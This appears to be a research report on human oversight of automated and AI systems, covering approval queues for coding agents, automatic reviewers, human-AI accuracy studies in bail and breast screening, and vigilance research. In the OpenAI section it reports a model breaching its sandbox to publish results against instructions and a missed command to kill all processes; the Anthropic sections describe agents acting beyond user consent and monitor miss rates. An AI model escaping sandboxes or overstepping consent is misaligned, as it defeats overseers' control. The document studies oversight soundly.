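Users appear to scrutinise plans more than actions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not prove that reviewing plans catches more errors.

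### How review becomes a bottleneck

If a review takes two minutes, one person can review 30 actions an hour. Ten agents that each take an action every two minutes produce 300 an hour, so reviewing them all requires at least ten people working full time. Requiring two people to confirm each action, as the AI Act does for biometric identification, would raise that to twenty. With one reviewer, the ten agents could take only 30 actions an hour, 90 per cent fewer than without the approval rule.

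The company could instead hold only one action in ten, which would send the reviewer 30 requests an hour. But the reviewer would then have no spare time, and a queue would build up whenever several requests arrived together. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and the reviewer can handle μ an hour, the average time from request to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

This standard formula assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average. It also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. With μ = 30, the results are:

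| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 per cent | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80 per cent | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90 per cent | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97 per cent | 60 minutes |

If requests rise from 15 to 27 an hour, the average time to get a decision rises from four minutes to 20, although each review still takes two minutes. To keep the average at four minutes, the company in this example could hold only one action in twenty for approval.

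The reviewer could also shorten the delay by working faster. If each review took one minute and 27 requests arrived an hour, each request would take less than two minutes on average, including the wait. But a hurried reviewer will probably miss more errors.

### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed change that has become part of a program's shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

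| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an automatic reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but its number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

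Review also became slower. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The slowest tenth of changes that received human comments took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review.

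Other research on speed is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by five coding agents merged faster on average than those written by people. However, people may give agents simpler tasks, and comparing averages corrects for this less fully than comparing changes by the same author.

### What the study can and cannot show

He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This removes stable differences between developers and any change that affected the whole company. The estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

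The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the method can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of a developer's decision to work differently. Estimates of the average increase in output from adoption ranged from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the version of the calculation, and one was not statistically significant. The increase grew as developers used AI more. The main estimate for April 2026 is that output was about 1.5 times what it would have been without AI.

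The evidence on review is weaker because it comes from one company, with no similar company for comparison. Human review there became rarer and less detailed as volume grew, but the company also chose to introduce automatic reviewers and approval. It had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that the missing human reviews were useless. Human review may catch few serious errors, or the automatic reviewers may have caught those errors instead. The damage may also take longer to appear, since someone has to notice a problem and choose to undo the change. The share of pull requests merged is even less informative, because a more lenient reviewer merges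 more.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of code from 224 organisations, suggests that AI does not always reduce review this much. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

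### How often users approve, interrupt or switch off prompts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people respond to approval requests. In its undated account of the automatic mode, it reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests, and its August 2026 figure is 97 per cent. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 actions in 100 if 97 were safe.

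Many users stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

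Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Other users have switched off much of the protection. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Requiring approval for too many harmless actions can therefore leave dangerous ones unreviewed.

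### Why approval becomes routine

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a user needs 20 seconds to read each request properly, the user will spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous action. Someone who approves everything without reading will get the same result on most days and finish sooner, so users learn from experience to stop reading.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would notice a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

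The testers were working on an artificial project, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make automatic review the default. Still, 17 per cent is a low catch rate for users who have not had much time to tire. Sending fewer requests may not be enough, and the remaining ones may need to make the danger easier to see.

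### Holding only the risky actions

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be the exception, and that a system whose users must routinely intervene needs reconfiguring or replacing. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises Codex users who find that too many mundane actions need review to adjust the sandbox to cover those actions before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

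Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions by risk. It lets the agent read files freely and edit files within the project, where users can review and undo changes. A second AI model examines most other actions, such as commands and requests to websites. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then decides whether to block it. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

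Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last column shows how many ordinary actions a company with 300 actions an hour would send to a human reviewer if it sent every flagged action.

| | Ordinary actions flagged | Unwanted actions missed | Ordinary actions sent to a person per hour |
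|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 25.5 |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 1.2 |

With the fast check alone, the reviewer would be busy 85 per cent of the time and a decision would take about 13 minutes on average. Adding the slower check almost removes the queue but lets through more than twice as many unwanted actions. The fast check alone stops more unwanted actions only if the reviewer pays attention. A reviewer who refused 17 per cent of the dangerous actions they saw would stop about 16 per cent of all such actions, compared with the 83 per cent that the two checks block automatically.

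The 17 per cent miss rate rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a change does not authorise the agent to overwrite its history.

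OpenAI uses a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions to illustrate how much time automatic review could save. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven, and after three of the refusals the agent stopped to ask the user. At two minutes each, a person would need 24 hours to review all 720 actions but six minutes to answer the three questions. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

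Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. This is a rare estimate of how much approval prompts reduce output, but it probably overstates the effect if the most active developers are also the most likely to switch to automatic mode.

Automatic review may catch more errors than an inattentive user, but it does little to help an organisation that requires approval so that a particular person is answerable for each action. Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, rather than relying on automatic mode.

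### OpenAI's restricted long-running model

In its July 2026 account, OpenAI describes restricting a whole model, not just individual actions. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given its own staff limited access to it. In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public project's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly.

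After this and other incidents, including the one with the disguised credential, OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after changing both the model and the controls around it. Some of the changes gave people more opportunity to intervene:

- The pause gave staff time to study the failures and build new tests from them.
- Users could inspect long sessions more easily and see what the agent had done.
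- When the new monitoring system stopped a session, the user could examine it and decide whether to let the work continue.

The rest of the protection was automatic. OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, which reduces errors without involving a supervisor. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The user's decision depends on this system, because the user gets no alert about a problem it misses. Zhu and Cai's warning against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control applies here.

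OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

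OpenAI does not say how often the monitoring system stopped a session or how many of those stops were false alarms, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the restriction reduced performance. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. If a false alarm stopped an overnight session at 2 a.m. and the user didn't look at it until 9 a.m., the model would lose seven hours of working time, even if the review took two minutes.

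## Measuring the accuracy lost or gained when people can overrule an algorithm

Requiring approval slows software down, and letting the reviewer overrule it also changes how often the final decision is right. To measure that change, researchers need to compare accuracy on the same cases for the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person after seeing the algorithm's answer. They also need a reliable way to find out afterwards which answers were right.

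### Choosing the comparison

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks for which researchers had all three results. In both, people saw an algorithm's prediction before making the final decision.

| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

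Many studies compare only the first and last columns, which helps in deciding whether to give people the algorithm at all. By that comparison, the algorithm raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points. But an owner deciding whether the algorithm should act alone or only advise has to compare the last two columns. Limiting it to advice lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds.

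Even the right comparison shows only the net effect of overrides on accuracy. The algorithm gets 27 of 100 hotel reviews wrong. People might have corrected three of those errors and changed seven correct answers to wrong ones, or corrected 15 and changed 19. Accuracy falls from 73 to 69 per cent either way, but people who catch 15 errors are worth keeping if the designer can get them to override less freely, whereas people who catch three contribute little. Separating caught errors from false overrides requires a record of the algorithm's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer in each case.

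The algorithm and the reviewer also have to be judged on comparable cases. If the algorithm handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to the reviewer, the reviewer can look less accurate than the algorithm even if they are more accurate on both kinds.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

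People working with an algorithm did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second difference varied with the task and with whether the people or the algorithm did better alone.

| Experiments | People with an algorithm, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
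| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Algorithm better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input, so the results are directly relevant to human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the algorithm are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, the power to overrule helps most on tasks where people outperform the algorithm, which are also the tasks the owner has least reason to automate fully. Showing people the algorithm's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

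The average loss from human review varies with the studies included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the better of two noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by chance.

### Experiments with generative AI

The earlier experiments mostly used algorithms that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, such as language models. Their results, dated 26 October 2026, draw on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

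The larger loss does not show that combining people with AI has become less effective, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments flagged as outliers. The newer estimate also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the other 91 per cent did not test the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether the person improved the AI's answers or made them worse.

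AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A checking agent built on a different company's model found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from a small check of 30 papers, and the researchers' own checks were equally small. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that newer ones have surpassed. It also combines speed, accuracy and quality, which are not equally important to an owner.

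Dividing a task between the person and the AI may be an alternative to letting people overrule the AI. Combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm result. The newer evidence is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

### People who used the algorithm more but did not correct it

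Letting people change an algorithm's answers may make them more willing to use it. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, as they report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had chosen human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

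When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small one, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it less.

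A supervisor is supposed to do the opposite. A possible reason is that people can recognize an error as large only if they already have a good idea of the answer. A student who can't tell whether a profile belongs at the 40th or the 75th percentile has no reason to question either figure. The task was artificial and the students were not experts in it, so a specialist might do better, but practice may not be enough. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

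Using the model more did not improve accuracy here, because the alternative was just as accurate, but it could elsewhere. Suppose an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time and people alone are right 70 per cent of the time. If letting people make changes raises use of the algorithm from 66 to 73 per cent of decisions, average accuracy rises by 0.7 points. That gain disappears if their changes lower the algorithm's accuracy by one point.

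### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

The students' predictions could be checked against real test scores. A bail judge's decisions are harder to check, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges, who were free to disagree, detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those whom it would have detained.

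Suppose the algorithm would release 100 people and a judge jails ten of them. The records then cover the behaviour of only the other 90. If the judge had good reason to think the ten were dangerous, the other 90 are safer as a group than the full 100, and the algorithm looks better than it is. If the ten were harmless, it looks worse. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed that all or none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct.

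They narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly all of them. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, calculate the share released and the rate of misconduct among them.
2. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released everyone in the group.
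3. Repeat this for other risk scores, to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates poor judgement from strictness. It compares a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. If the judge follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers to jail more people, the judge and the algorithm have the same misconduct rate.

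On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 per cent did worse than releasing people at random, though the 69 per cent figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. At the judges' existing release rates, automatic decisions would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

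The jailed defendants were probably not an especially dangerous group. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if they had released everyone is 14.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 9 per cent among those they jailed. This calculation is rough, because if the estimate for everyone were one percentage point higher, the figure for jailed defendants would be about 15 per cent.

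The results depend on extending the line correctly, but they hold up under several other methods. In one, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87 per cent still did worse. The study has no data on the same judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the recommendations improved their decisions.

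### What the better judges knew

About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. Better and worse judges overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used, so override rates would not have identified the better judges. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, and relied less on money bail.

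Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

These explanations are tentative because the estimate for any one judge is noisy. The "better" group includes every judge with less than a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members may not have beaten it. But skill did persist, as judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second. A court could therefore give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would need many cases to identify them.

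### Breast screening: advising, replacing one reader, or clearing a scan alone

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

The largest studies of AI in radiology are about breast screening. Many programmes have two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI can advise these readers, replace one of them, or clear low-risk mammograms without a person reading them. Three studies published in 2026 cover these arrangements.

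In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

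Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. Pairs of human readers made the final decision when the AI and the first reader disagreed. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed every case that the AI and the first reader had both marked for recall.

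A Spanish trial went further and left about two-thirds of mammograms to the AI alone, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The results below come from the abstract that the Institut national du cancer (2026) reproduces.

| | Sweden: AI sorts and advises | London: AI replaces one reader | Spain: AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|---|
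| Human reading workload | 44% fewer readings | About 40% less reading time | 63.6% lower |
| Cancers found, with AI and without | 80.5% and 73.8% | 49.2% and 48.0% | 7.3 and 6.3 per 1,000 women |
| False alarms or recalls | 1.5% of healthy women in both groups | 3.2% of healthy women with AI, 3.5% without | 14.8% more recalls in total |

Sweden's higher percentages do not show that its screening was better than London's, because the London study also counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no reader had spotted. A woman who isn't recalled has no further tests to show whether that decision was right. The bail study has a similar problem with jailed defendants, but a missed cancer may still be found later, so a long follow-up helps fill in the missing outcomes.

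The Swedish trial gives the strongest evidence that AI can safely reduce human reading of scans. Cancer was diagnosed between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference, which headlines described as a 12 per cent reduction, could easily be due to chance. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not materially worse on this measure. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologists improved on the AI's decisions. Gommers told ScienceBlog (*AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*) that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals.

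The Spanish trial removed people from some decisions, and the programme found more cancers with much less work. It also recalled more women, and the increase exceeded the researchers' preset margin. But the number of cancers found does not show how many were missed among the mammograms that nobody read.

### When readers overruled the AI

The London study is the most informative about overruling because it records decisions before and after the pairs of readers intervened. Before they intervened, the study counted a woman as recalled if either the first reader or the AI flagged her for recall.

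| First reader and AI | Before the final decision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers originally found at that screening | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The readers spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall, but they also decided not to recall 117 women who had cancer or later turned out to have it. That is about 33 needless recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared at this stage.

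In 93 of the cancer cases, the AI had correctly recommended a recall and the readers overruled it. Experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. In 36 of those, the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so readers who checked the area it marked would have found no cancer there. In another 24 cases, the AI marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it. Warren and colleagues think a better AI tool with clearer explanations could help readers keep more of these early detections.

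An evaluation that ignores how people overrule AI can make a planned system look better than it will be. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI alone found 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, but it falsely recalled 5.7 per cent of healthy women, against the reader's 4.8 per cent. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased detection by 17.7 per cent. In the London study, where people made the final decisions, the same change increased detection by less than 3 per cent. The two studies used different samples, so human overruling may not explain the whole difference.

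Letting people overrule the algorithm also took time. The London readers had to settle 53 per cent more cases than when both initial readers were human. The estimated 40 per cent saving in reading time includes this extra work, assuming that a final decision takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### What accuracy leaves out

Supporters of human review can argue that it may still be justified when it lowers the accuracy score. Reviewers may know something that the algorithm doesn't or care more about some errors than others, and the people affected may be owed a decision by another person.

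Researchers can test whether extra knowledge helps. In the bail study, it helped about a tenth of the judges, and the rest seem to have used it badly. Extra knowledge can also mislead experts. The London readers wrongly overruled the AI in 93 cancer cases. They had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of these cases and said that the mammograms had affected about two-thirds of those decisions. However, these cases include only the AI's correct recalls, and earlier mammograms may also have helped the readers dismiss many of its false alarms.

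It is harder to tell a difference in values from a mistake. A reader who dismisses 33 needless recalls but also misses one cancer is right if a missed cancer does less than 33 times the harm of a needless recall. Researchers can count each kind of error, but someone still has to choose the weights, as in any calculation of net benefit. Angelova and colleagues tried several weightings. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the judges probably did not do worse because they cared more about serious crimes.

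Supervisors may also weigh errors by the consequences for themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the advice is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. Whether supervisors override an algorithm therefore does not always show what they think is right.

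An accuracy study can estimate how many more offences result from giving defendants a human decision, which in this city was about 300 a year, but it can't show whether defendants are owed one. Researchers can also check whether people receive the kind of decision that such a claim implies. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing.

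## Testing the supervisor and deciding when to loosen the limit

The judges and radiologists in those studies had to decide the case in front of them. Many other supervisors wait for a rare failure, and extra time to respond doesn't help if they don't notice it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what an effective supervisor needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. A speed cap or a delay mainly adds to the supervisor's power. It does little for someone whose mind wanders because overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is dull, or for the operator in Tempe, who was watching her phone.

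### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such lapses are likely. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that a computer runs until something goes wrong and an operator has to take over. Designers automate the plant because they think the operator is unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

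Automation makes those tasks harder. A practised operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched for months may be out of practice, but has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes unusual skill. The operator also lacks the feel for what the plant is doing that manual operators used to acquire by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

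Operators also struggle to monitor the computer. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors than they can, and does so faster. In an early case for an oversight limit, Bainbridge argued that if the operator must monitor the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even when these are less efficient.

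She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She also reported a concern that early systems relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

### What the experiments found

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watched or listened for occasional brief signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since then, report that detection declined after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within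 the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that its cause is still in dispute.

Supervisors usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults track a target, manage fuel and watch four gauges in a simulated cockpit. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. A computer fixed most of them, and the person had to catch the rest. The computer's reliability stayed at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent for one group, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for the other.

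The group whose computer varied in reliability was soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the computer missed, while the group whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. When the computer stopped fixing faults for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that the difference between the groups emerged after about 20 minutes, and that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. These faults stayed visible for up to ten seconds, whereas Mackworth's signals were brief, which may explain why his results seem to conflict with the gauge-only finding.

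The experiment supports only part of the claim that reliable machines make people poor supervisors. People in the constant group did about equally badly at both levels of reliability, so the machine's predictability mattered, rather than its level of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they did not test this.

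### Drivers and users of AI agents

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* found similar results on real roads. It followed 29 people who drove for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In the second fortnight, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. Two of the three groups had become worse since the first fortnight. The third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

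In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they answered its attention reminders in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that the number of reminders rose every week while the number that escalated fell. The drivers had apparently learned how to satisfy the monitor without watching the road more. Both studies are small, and drivers may have used the automation on easier stretches of road, where looking away briefly is less dangerous.

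In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users of AI agents face the same problem, because approving an agent's work gives them less practice at the thinking that good review requires. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, which testers refused even less often late in a session than at the start.

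Improving a machine can increase the number of uncorrected errors if its supervisor then catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a machine improves from 50 errors in 1,000 decisions to 20, and its supervisor, who now sees fewer errors, catches 40 per cent of them instead of 80. The number of uncorrected errors rises from 10 to 12. If the machine later makes only one error in 10,000 decisions, a supervisor who reviews 100 decisions a day will see an error about once every 100 working days.

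### How to test a supervisor

An organisation can't measure its supervisors' catch rate by waiting for real errors, because an error that nobody notices leaves no record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries. A thorough test has five steps:

1. Define success in advance. For the porter watching the hospital cart, it might be pressing the stop button within two seconds of a person stepping out.
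2. Insert errors that resemble real ones, some obvious and some subtle, where a miss can do no harm. A software harness can show the user a dangerous command that it will never run.
3. Record separately whether the supervisor noticed, responded correctly and did so in time. A supervisor who succeeds nine times in ten at each stage prevents only 73 per cent of the harm.
4. Include outputs known to be correct, and count the false overrides.
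5. Repeat the test late in a shift and after weeks without a real failure.

Errors planted to test a supervisor should be rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people looked for a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six. When targets were more common, people detected more of them and also raised more false alarms. A test that plants an error in every tenth decision will therefore overstate how well a supervisor detects errors at the normal rate of one in a thousand. Bainbridge also warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. Telling supervisors afterwards which errors were planted should limit the loss of trust, and the feedback may improve their vigilance.

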